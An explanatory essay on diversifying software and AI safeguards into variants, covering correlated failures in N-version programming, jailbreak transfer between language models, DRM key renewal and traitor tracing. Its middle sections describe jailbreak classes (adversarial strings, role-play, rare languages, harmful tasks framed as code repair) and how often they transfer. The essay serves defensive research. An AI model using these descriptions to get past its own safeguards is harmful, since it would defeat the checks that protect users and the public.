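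Software updates often contain only the bytes that changed, so a vendor would have to make a separate patch for each unique copy of a program. But diversifying every release also helps hide what an update fixes. Attackers compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw, then attack people who have not installed the update. Diversification makes the real change hard to find among thousands of meaningless ones.

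Some projects support reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the public source code and check that the result matches the official file exactly, showing that nobody has tampered with it. With diversified copies, this works only if the checker has the seed used to randomize the copy. But anyone with the seed, the source code and the compiler can rebuild that exact copy and develop an exploit on it, so the vendor can't simply publish the seeds.

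### Crash reports

Crash reporting is the problem that researchers have worked out in most detail. Many programs use Breakpad, a free tool from Google, which sends the developer a report when the program crashes. The report contains the registers and the stack, including the addresses of the instructions involved. The developer's server looks up those addresses in a symbol file, which records the line of source code behind each one, and groups reports that have the same cause. This still works with ASLR, because distances within each block are the same for everyone, but in diversified copies the same bug produces different addresses for every user.

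Storing a symbol file for each copy takes too much space. *△Breakpad* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2017) reports a file of about 8 megabytes for the largest program tested, so a million copies would need about 8 terabytes for a single release. The server could instead recompile the crashed copy, but this requires a lot of computing power and an exact replica of the developer's build system.

Abrath and colleagues had each copy carry its own seed and send it with the crash report. The server keeps one ordinary symbol file and a log of every point where the compiler could have made a random choice. It uses the seed to repeat the choices and adjusts the symbol file to match. The adjusted file is not quite right, because small changes can have side effects. On the ARM processors they used, for example, extra padding can make a distance too large to fit into one instruction, so the compiler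 has to rearrange the code around it. Each copy therefore also carries a small correction, which the server applies at the end.

Abrath and colleagues tested the method with shuffled functions, NOPs and stack padding, and it reproduced the correct symbol files. The additional data averaged 0.2% of the program's size and took up at most about 7 kilobytes. Rebuilding a symbol file took 15.6 times as long as analyzing an ordinary crash, but only about three seconds for the largest program, and they expected faster code to cut the time tenfold. A developer with many variants of an AI safeguard would need similar records to find out why one variant blocked a harmless request.

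The method limits how a vendor can diversify. Abrath and colleagues chose changes that a server can easily repeat, and they expect that deeper restructuring, such as merging functions, would not fit the method. Crash reports also become more sensitive because they now contain the seed, and anyone who obtains it can work out the layout of that user's copy. Abrath and colleagues therefore provide for encrypting this data.

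## Which flaws survive in every variant?

Diversifying a program does not help against semantic flaws, for a reason that takes two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every variant of a program preserves the behavior its designers intended.
2. A semantic flaw lies in that intended behavior.
3. So every variant keeps the flaw, and an exploit that relies on nothing else works on all of them.

Cox and colleagues made the first premise a formal requirement for their paired variants and called it normal equivalence. The second premise is a definition, so the hard part is deciding which flaws fit it.

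A buffer overflow exploit copied from one variant to another will most likely fail. Designers never decide what should happen when input runs past the end of a buffer, so the variants can behave differently there.

Database injection is harder to classify. Many websites build database commands by pasting a visitor's text, such as a name to look up, into a template. If the text contains words of the database language, the database may run them as part of the command and return other people's records. This behavior is unintended, but shuffling the code does not prevent it, because the exploit contains no memory addresses and the compiler preserves the mistake in every copy of the site. A second team of programmers might have sent the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, which would make the exploit fail. A defender could also give each copy its own database keywords,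 just as instruction set randomization gives each copy its own machine language.

A missing permission check can survive even a complete rewrite. Suppose an online shop shows an invoice to any customer who enters its number, because the specification doesn't require that the invoice belong to that customer. An attacker can then read other customers' invoices just by entering their numbers. Ten teams that follow this specification will all build shops with the same flaw, unless a programmer adds the check anyway.

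Whether a flaw counts as semantic depends on what the variants share. Copies from one compiler share their source code, while separately written programs share only a specification. Database injection is therefore in effect a semantic flaw for a defender who varies the compilation, but an implementation-level flaw for one who has several teams write the program separately.

### Variants with different algorithms

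A defender can also keep the specification and change the algorithm. *Algorithm Diversity for Resilient Systems* (Stoller and Liu, 2019) compared this with changes a diversifying compiler makes, such as adding idle instructions and reordering code, on six standard problems, including sorting and searching, with three to six programs for each. On a scale where 0 means identical, changing the algorithm made the sequence of executed instructions differ by 0.90 on average, compared with 0.23 for the compiler-style changes. For sorting, the compiler-style changes left the order in which a program reads its input unchanged, while a different algorithm changed it by 0.77. This difference could matter because outside attackers usually reach a program through its input, but the scores measure how different two programs are, not how well they resist attacks.

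Different algorithms can also give different results when the specification allows more than one. If two customers have the same name, one sorting algorithm keeps them in their original order and another may swap them, and both lists are correctly sorted. This weakens the first premise, because variants have to agree only on what the specification requires, and a flaw in the behavior it leaves open may be missing from some of them. These differences also make it harder to run variants side by side, because a monitor can flag a harmless difference as an attack. When Stoller and Liu paired two algorithms that let computers take turns using a shared resource, they had to exempt some message types from the monitor's synchronization because only one of the algorithms sends them.

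### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had already tried to make software more reliable by combining separately written programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method targets accidental errors, but like diversified defenses, it works only if the versions fail on different inputs.

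In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks radar points against fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

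Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If program i fails with probability p_i and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a test is P_0 = Π(1 − p_i), and the chance that exactly one fails is P_1 = P_0 Σ p_i/(1 − p_i). Two or more fail together with probability 1 − P_0 − P_1. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 126 such tests in a million, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255.

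Copying between students would not explain this, because all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, but remembered only one of the two angles that indicate a line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

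Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out a mathematical model of such coincident errors. Its central quantity, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* writes as θ(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

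E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so when some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than independence would imply, even if the programmers work separately. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, one program in ten fails on each of them, and no program fails on anything else. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, so two independently failing programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000.

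Shared failures matter even more for security than for reliability, because attackers choose their inputs. The average version in the experiment failed on only 0.07% of the random tests, but on each of two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed. An attacker who knew one of those inputs could have made 30% of the versions fail.

One remedy is to require the variants to differ. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) distinguishes random diversity, where teams work separately, from enforced diversity, where they deliberately use different algorithms or data structures. If the inputs that are hard for one group differ from those that are hard for the other, the covariance of the two groups' difficulties replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be zero or negative. The paper also cites studies in which competing database and web servers shared very few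 failures.

Advocates of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had tested a single small program, warned that the result might not extend to others, and never concluded that N-version programming was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more reliable.

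Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of the 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Another group of failures came from the specification, which didn't say how to measure an angle.

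Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in code from twelve models for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt's wording.

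### Where jailbreaks fall

Language models have no exact specification. Developers describe the behavior they want in written policies and train it with examples, so nobody can prove that two safeguards are equivalent. The first premise therefore holds only roughly.

Some jailbreaks resemble implementation-level flaws. Attackers can use automated search to find a string of characters, often nonsensical, that makes one model comply. The string works because of that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it may not work on a model with different weights. Such strings sometimes transfer, but Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict.

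Other jailbreaks present a harmful task as legitimate work, as did the code-repair request that got past Fable 5. If an honest user and an attacker send the same text, a safeguard that sees only the text has to treat them alike. Choosing among variants at random doesn't change this. If three of ten variants block the text, random assignment stops 30% of both attackers and honest users. To tell them apart, the defender needs information outside the text, such as a verified identity or account history.

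Many jailbreaks lie between these extremes. An attacker may ask the model to play a character, or write the request in a rare language or an unusual encoding. Developers want their models to play roles and understand rare languages, but they don't want the safeguards to fail in these cases, and a better-trained variant could avoid the failure. But the failure isn't specific to one model's weights, because any developer whose safety training contains few examples in a rare language is likely to have the same gap. Such prompts resemble the hard inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the number of variants they break has to be measured.

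### Do separately trained models share weaknesses?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Developers may therefore find it harder to get variety from other companies' models as those models improve.

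A public competition gave more direct evidence about jailbreaks than mistakes on exam questions do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most of the successful attacks on AI agents fitted one model and one forbidden behavior, but a significant subset worked on several models with minimal changes. Figures like these can exaggerate transfer. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could see a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it for others. Real attackers can also adapt strategies this way, but that is different from one unchanged prompt working on every model.

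Angell and colleagues tested the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. They considered two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks. Defenders can therefore expect similar variants to share vulnerabilities, but dissimilar variants may share them too.

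*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared the answers of 82 models from 24 providers. Models that answered alike also tended to have similar overall attack success rates, even when the comparison used only harmless prompts. However, this similarity predicts how often attacks succeed, not which ones, so two models could each fail against 30% of attacks without having a single one in common.

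Helm and colleagues also gave one small Google model 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions given before the user's request. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Changing the system prompt is an easy way to create variants, but many of them may be much more vulnerable than the best one.

### Training the same model again

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured which prompts break which models. They started with 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models trained on the same collection differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

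For every pair of models, the table shows the correlation between the success rates of individual prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the success rates on the two models match, apart from a constant shift or scale. The table also shows how often a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other, and how well the most successful 10% of prompts on one model worked on the other.

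| What the two models share | Correlation | Near-certain jailbreaks that carry over | Success of the strongest tenth, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither the run nor the text | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Repeating only the safety training, with the same data in a new order, hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. This is a problem for a defender who wants variants that take little compute to train, although new safety data might make more difference. Repeating the initial training had a much larger effect, and choosing different text as well added little.

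The results in the last column limit how much a defender gains from this, because an attacker who collects the strongest prompts against one model can expect them to work almost as well on a separately trained one. The ranking of individual attacks does change. In a set of 91 jailbreak templates, into which an attacker can insert different requests, the template that worked best against a model was still the best after a new initial training run in only 27% of pairs. But an attacker whose best template fails can try the next one on the list.

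Chang and colleagues also separated what is common to all models from what is specific to one run, by estimating and subtracting each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. After the subtraction, the gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run models grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A template's general strength corresponds to difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and it carries over between models. How well a particular template works with a particular request depends much more on the individual run, so it behaves like an implementation-level flaw.

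These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and all belonged to one family with the same architecture. The automated judge also missed many refusals, but the difference between shared and separate runs remained when people labeled a sample of the answers. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models share more errors, so large models may differ less. Testing this would take a lot of computing, since a single initial training run for a model seven times as large took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-center chip. A defender who wanted variants of this kind would need a full training run for each one.

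## What has individualizing each copy done for copy protection?

Making copies differ is much easier when only a secret number changes. Film studios rely on this in digital rights management (DRM), the technology that lets customers play a film or game but not copy it. DRM is hard to defend because the attacker owns the player and can take it apart at leisure. The designers of Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD therefore expected their protection to be broken, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the interesting question was how well the formats would recover (Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*).

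The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected DVDs, was supposed to let studios shut out players whose keys had leaked. But many players shared the same keys, so shutting out one would have disabled many others, according to *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The encryption also proved trivial to break. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) says studios could have repaired CSS only by making every DVD player obsolete.

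### Device keys in AACS

HD DVD and Blu-ray use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its licensing body, AACS LA, gives each player its own set of secret device keys. Every disc carries a media key block, a table of encrypted entries from which all valid players can compute the same media key using their different device keys. The media key unlocks the title keys, which unlock the film.

AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) describes how to shut out a single player. In an example with eight players, each player is a leaf of a tree, and each leaf has its own key. A player can compute the keys of the other seven leaves, but not its own. To revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the media key of new discs with player 3's leaf key, so only the other seven players can decrypt it.

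This isn't enough to revoke players 3 and 6 together, because each can compute the other's leaf key. Every branch of the tree therefore has a separate system of keys, which only the players on that branch hold. New discs then carry two encrypted copies of the media key, one under player 3's leaf key in the system for players 1 to 4 and the other under player 6's leaf key in the system for players 5 to 8. Neither player can decrypt either copy, because each lacks its own leaf key and has no keys from the other player's system.

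The real tree has about two billion leaves. Players can compute lower keys from higher ones, so they don't have to store billions of keys. The key block grows with the number of revoked players, not the number sold, so it still fits on a disc.

Revocation affects only discs made afterwards. Older discs keep their old key block, so a stolen key can always decrypt them. AACS LA also has to identify a stolen key before it can revoke it. And the specification allows several players to share one set of device keys, which brings back part of the problem with CSS.

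### The first renewal

Attackers began publishing keys for individual AACS discs around December 2006. In February 2007, a member of the Doom9 internet forum extracted a key from a software player. Halderman (2007) reported in *AACS* that this key could decrypt every existing HD DVD and Blu-ray disc.

AACS LA could have revoked the affected software at once, but that would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). AACS LA had also promised manufacturers 90 days' notice in its licenses. New keys could be issued quickly, but the developers had to restructure their programs to hide the keys better. Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton center's blog, noted that studios reportedly postponed some discs in the meantime.

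The first discs with a new key block were due in stores on May 22, and the leaked keys failed on them. But on May 17 SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until AACS LA had revoked the others. The response took three months, and SlySoft's customers could copy the new discs from the first day they were on sale.

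Revoking a known key can backfire. A post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series considers an attacker who keeps a player's device keys private and publishes only the title keys of some films each week. If AACS LA revokes the device keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret, and publishing them would expose every older disc. AACS LA may therefore do better to tolerate the leak, and an attacker who understands this can publish few enough title keys to avoid revocation.

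### A security program on every disc

AACS can replace keys, but the rules for using them are built into the player. Kocher and colleagues proposed putting the rules on the disc instead. Their company, Cryptography Research, held patents on the idea and developed it into BD+, an additional layer of protection on some Blu-ray discs.

In this design, the player contains a small interpreter that runs the security program stored on each disc inserted. The program reads details such as the player's model, software version, memory contents and connected screen. It can also have the player do calculations with its secret keys, without getting access to the keys. If everything looks normal, the program lets the player decrypt the film. If it finds signs of a known break, it can stop playback, reduce the picture quality or prompt the user to install an update.

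If attackers break a player in March, studios can add a check for that break to discs produced in April, and no customer needs a new player. A mistake in one film's program doesn't weaken the others. Kocher and colleagues expected "a chess game" between pirates and publishers, in which new films would be better protected than old ones.

They also wanted manufacturers to bear the losses from bad security. Under CSS, manufacturers paid for the protection but lost nothing when it failed. Cryptography Research had stopped auditing CSS products because vendors only wanted proof that theirs were not the least secure on the market. With BD+, a studio could refuse to let its best films play on a badly protected player.

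In July 2007 the analyst Richard Doherty predicted that BD+ would probably hold for ten years. Eight months later, SlySoft quoted his prediction in an announcement, published by CDRLabs, that it had broken BD+. Individualization did limit the break, which worked on most BD+ titles but not on the newest, *Hitman*, according to *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* (Bender, 2008).

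By then Macrovision had bought BD+, paying $45 million in November 2007, according to BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008). Macrovision updated the protection, and some customers complained that their discs would no longer play. In December 2008 SlySoft broke the third version, which TechSpot described as only a month old. BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008) reported that SlySoft also stopped selling lifetime updates with its €79 program and switched to yearly subscriptions. Macrovision's updates did not stop copying, but they made it a continuing expense instead of a one-time purchase.

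| Protection | First discs | Break | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACS, original keys | April 2006 | February 2007 | 10 months |
| AACS, first renewal | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | none |
| BD+, first version | summer 2007 | March 2008 | about 8 months |
| AACS, spring 2008 renewal | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
| AACS, autumn 2008 renewal | October 2008 | April 2009 | 6 months |
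| BD+, third version | November 2008 | December 2008 | about 1 month |

How much this time is worth depends on how fast a film loses its commercial value. A later post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series models the contest between studio and attackers. It assumes that a disc's value declines exponentially, with 37% left after L days, and that attackers break a new player every C days on average. If both sides use their best strategies, the studio keeps about C/(C + L) of the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would have brought.

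A simpler case gives the same formula. A break after T days leaves the studio with 1 − e^(−T/L) of a disc's value, and if breaks come at random times with mean C, the average is C/(C + L). For a film with L = 90 days, the studio keeps 25% of the value on average if breaks come every 30 days, and 73% if they come every 240 days. The post's guess was that C would be weeks and L months. In the model, AACS LA can also revoke a player as soon as someone uses it for copying, and the studio keeps less if revocation requires 90 days' notice.

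### Denuvo and PC games

Denuvo, owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells protection for PC games. It builds its checks into each game separately, so removing them from one game doesn't remove them from the next. This can delay a crack for longer than most of the disc renewals did. *Black Myth: Wukong*, which came out in August 2024, was still uncracked at the end of 2025 and went about a year and a half without being cracked, according to a headline linked in PCGURU's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026).

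PCGURU distinguishes true cracks of individual Denuvo games in 2026 from a more general bypass that required players to switch off some of Windows' security. The bypass was risky for players, but it spared attackers much of the work that per-title protection is meant to cause.

Crackers have also become faster at making true cracks. Sobiraj (2026) reported in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that voices38, the best-known cracker, released five at once in early September after a 21-day pause. That is about four days per game, though voices38 may have started some of them earlier. Sobiraj took the release as a sign that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. Per-title protection slows crackers less if tools built for one game save most of the work on the next.

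Denuvo then sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Irdeto also asked a court for information that would reveal the cracker's identity. Soon afterwards, DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses, announced its closure (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Cracks of individual games continued (Tagliaferri, 2026, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). Kocher and colleagues had predicted in 2003 that stopping the most determined pirates would still take law enforcement.

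### Reusable breaks and reusable outputs

Individual keys and programs protect the mechanism that decrypts a film but not the decrypted film itself, a limit that Kocher and colleagues acknowledged. An attacker can extract a player's keys, keep them secret, and upload only the decrypted films. AACS LA then has no stolen key to examine, and viewers can play the films without a key.

An attacker with a player's device keys can choose what to publish, as Freedom to Tinker explains, and the choice determines how much revocation can achieve:

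| What the attacker publishes | Who can use it | What revocation stops |
|---|---|---|
| The player's device keys | anyone, on any disc the player can open | use on later discs |
| One film's title key | anyone with the same disc | nothing for that film |
| The decrypted film | anyone | nothing for that film |

Device keys are a reusable break because they can decrypt one film after another until AACS LA revokes them. A decrypted film is a reusable output. For a language model, the jailbreak corresponds to the keys and the model's answer corresponds to the decrypted film.

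Some harmful answers, such as instructions for making a toxin or a finished piece of malware, resemble the film because people can copy them without going back to the model. Assigning each account one of several model variants does little to contain such answers. If a jailbreak beats only one of eight variants and ten people try it, at least one of them will probably succeed and can then post the answer for the other nine.

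Other answers are useful only to the person who asked. An intruder in a company's network needs new advice at every obstacle, and a fraudster needs new replies for every victim. An amateur whose laboratory procedure fails needs help with that failure. In these cases, seven out of eight people get nothing from the jailbreak, and the eighth loses access once the developer switches to a variant that resists it.

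Many outputs stay useful only for a while. Exploit code, for example, loses most of its value once users have installed the patch. Renewal keeps roughly C/(C + L) of the benefit of perfect protection, where C is the time attackers need for each new jailbreak and L is the time an output stays useful. If C is one month, renewal keeps half of the benefit for exploit code that stays useful for a month, but less than 1% for weapons instructions that stay useful for ten years.

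This second figure is probably too pessimistic, because it is based on attackers sharing everything they obtain. Film pirates do, but someone planning an attack has good reason not to. Viewers can also tell at once whether a copied film works, but someone with copied laboratory instructions may not know whether the model got them right, and may need its help again to carry them out.

Developers who host their own models can replace a safeguard for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier. Film studios can't do this with discs, because an old disc keeps its old key block. Developers who publish a model's weights have the same problem as the studios, because they can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

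## Can individual marks reveal who leaked an exploit?

AACS LA can revoke a player only after learning that its keys have leaked. Pay-television companies face the same problem when somebody sells pirate decoders. In 1994 the cryptographers Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed a solution called traitor tracing, in which every subscriber receives a different set of keys. The keys inside a pirate decoder then reveal which subscribers' keys the pirates used. If a developer gives accounts different safeguards, a published jailbreak might similarly reveal which account its author used.

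### Keys that identify a subscriber

A broadcaster encrypts each program with a program key and has to get that key to every subscriber. It could encrypt the program key separately for each subscriber, but with a million of them it would have to send a million encrypted copies.

*Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* describes a scheme that needs only 40 keys. Each subscriber has a 20-digit binary number, and each digit position has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Subscribers get the keys that match their own digits. The broadcaster splits the program key into 20 shares, one per position, and encrypts each share with both of that position's keys. A decoder needs all 20 shares, so one built from a single subscriber's keys must contain a key for every position, and together those keys reveal the subscriber's number.

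Two subscribers can defeat this by working together. If their numbers differ in ten digits, they can use either person's key for each of the ten. They can therefore make 1,024 different decoders, nearly all of which carry somebody else's number.

Chor, Fiat and Naor made such accidental matches rare. In their basic scheme, described in the encyclopedia entry *Tracing traitors*, the broadcaster chooses k, the largest number of cooperating traitors the scheme should withstand. It then creates a table of keys with ℓ rows and 2k² columns, and gives each subscriber one random key from every row. It also splits the program key into one share per row and encrypts each share with every key in that row.

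A pirate decoder needs a key from each of the ℓ rows, so at least one of the k traitors must have supplied ℓ/k or more of its keys. An innocent subscriber shares only about ℓ/(2k²) keys with the decoder by chance. The broadcaster accuses the subscriber who shares the most keys with the decoder.

The scheme needs about k² log₂ N rows to handle k traitors among N subscribers. For five traitors among a million subscribers, that is about 500 rows of 50 keys. At least one traitor supplied 100 keys or more, while an innocent subscriber matches about ten. The broadcaster has to send 25,000 encrypted shares, far more than 40 but far fewer than a million. The method is only guaranteed to find one traitor, so the others may escape.

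The broadcaster doesn't need to take the decoder apart. It can send specially prepared messages and observe which ones the decoder manages to decrypt.

### Marks in the content

Traitor tracing depends on finding the pirates' keys, so it fails if they share only the decrypted program. To trace the program itself, a distributor has to make each copy slightly different, which is called fingerprinting. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a film sent to reviewers before its release. Small differences in certain scenes each stand for one digit of a code that identifies the reviewer.

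Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied what happens when recipients compare their copies. The colluders can find and change any part of the mark that differs between their copies. The marking assumption is that they leave the mark unchanged wherever their copies agree, because they can't tell it from the rest of the data there.

Suppose two reviewers have the marks 0110 and 0011. The marks agree in the first and third positions, so any copy the reviewers make must have a 0 in the first and a 1 in the third. They can choose the other two digits freely and produce 0010, 0011, 0110 or 0111. If the distributor gave 0010 to a third reviewer, the first two can frame that reviewer.

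Boneh and Shaw proved that no fixed set of binary marks can rule out accusing an innocent user, according to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010). Suppose there are three users, and the mark in a leaked copy has, in each position, the digit that at least two of them share. Any two of the users could have produced this mark, because where their digits agree, that digit is the majority, and where they differ, they can choose the majority digit. Whichever user the distributor accuses, the other two may have made the copy. The distributor therefore has to choose the marks at random and keep them secret, so that colluders don't know other users' marks. Even then, a small chance of accusing an innocent user remains.

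### How long must a mark be?

Boneh and Shaw's codes grow in length with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square and proved that no code can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

In Tardos's code, the distributor picks a secret probability p for each position and gives each user a 1 there with probability p and a 0 otherwise. After finding a pirate copy, the distributor scores every user on the positions where the copy has a 1. A user who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent user matches one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel on average (0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × 1/3). The colluders' scores tend to rise because the copy contains their digits, and the distributor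 accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

The code needs about 100·c²·ln(1/ε) positions, where c is the number of colluders and ε is the probability of accusing a particular innocent user. For c = 5 and ε = 10^-9, this is 100 × 25 × 20.7, or about 52,000 positions. ε must be this small because the distributor tests every user. With a million users, this value keeps the chance of accusing any innocent person below one in a thousand. Raising ε to one in a million would shorten the code only to about 34,500 positions, and each investigation could accuse one innocent user on average. Doubling the number of colluders to ten would quadruple the length to about 207,000 positions.

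Later work found that much shorter codes are enough. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues achieved typical error rates with codes about a fifth of the original length. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives a constant of about 4.93 instead of 100 for large groups of colluders, and a lower limit of 2 for any code. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) reports that better methods of identifying colluders have reached that limit.

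| Code | Length | Positions for c = 5, ε = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 100·c²·ln(1/ε) | 52,000 |
| Škorić and colleagues | about a fifth of the original | 10,400 |
| Improved scoring, large c | 4.93·c²·ln(1/ε) | 2,600 |
| Lower limit, large c | 2·c²·ln(1/ε) | 1,000 |

The last two figures are rough, since their formulas hold for large groups and five colluders is a small one.

AACS uses fingerprinting against pirates who keep a player's keys secret and upload only films. All copies of a disc are identical, so the disc can't carry a separate mark for each customer. Instead, it can hold several slightly different versions of some short scenes. Each player has a set of sequence keys that opens only one version of each scene, so an uploaded film shows which versions the pirate's player could open. Extra versions take up disc space, and many players share the same combination in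 any one film. But the combinations change from film to film, so investigators can narrow down the player by comparing several uploads from the same source.

Researchers have also used Tardos's code to trace stolen neural networks. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) proposes a method for image classifiers that an owner gives to several parties. Each copy gives its own prearranged answers to secret test inputs, so the owner can query a suspicious model online and compare its answers with the records. Under the marking assumption, if thieves merge several copies, the merged model answers each test input as one of those copies would. *BlackCATT* (2026) argues that the standard ways of embedding watermarks are inherently vulnerable to collusion, and proposes training the copies so that they stay similar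 on their ordinary task.

### Attacks that carry traces of their source

An owner can mark a film or a model before handing it over, but a defender can't directly mark a jailbreak, because the attacker writes it. Tracing can therefore work only if developing an attack against one variant leaves signs of that variant in the attack.

Experiments with image classifiers show that an attack can reveal which version of a system it was developed against. In an adversarial example, an attacker changes an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it, for instance taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The changes depend on the classifier the attacker used for testing. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with four different secret settings, then trained another program to identify which one an adversarial example came from. It was right 72% of the time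 for one method of attack and 40% when they mixed three methods, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two of the settings were nearly the same, and the program often confused them.

In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deliberately built a trace into each copy of a model. They gave five buyers the same image classifier, but combined each copy with a different tracer, a small network that is easy to fool. An attacker who alters an image to change the classifier's answer mostly ends up fooling the tracer. Investigators run the altered image through all five tracers and accuse the buyer whose tracer reacts most strongly. With the strongest tracer setting, they identified the right copy 90 to 98% of the time, and the classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

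Those figures include many attacks that worked only on the attacker's own copy. With one attack method, 892 of 1,000 examples were of this kind, and the investigators traced all of them. For a defender worried about transfer, the tracing rates for examples that also fooled another copy matter most. The investigators traced 81 of 108 such examples (75%) from the first method and 322 of 342 (94%) from another.

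Tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50% when attackers had two copies and made images that fooled both. Fang and colleagues restored it to 97.5% by also making the main classifier different in each copy, but this requires training a separate classifier for each buyer.

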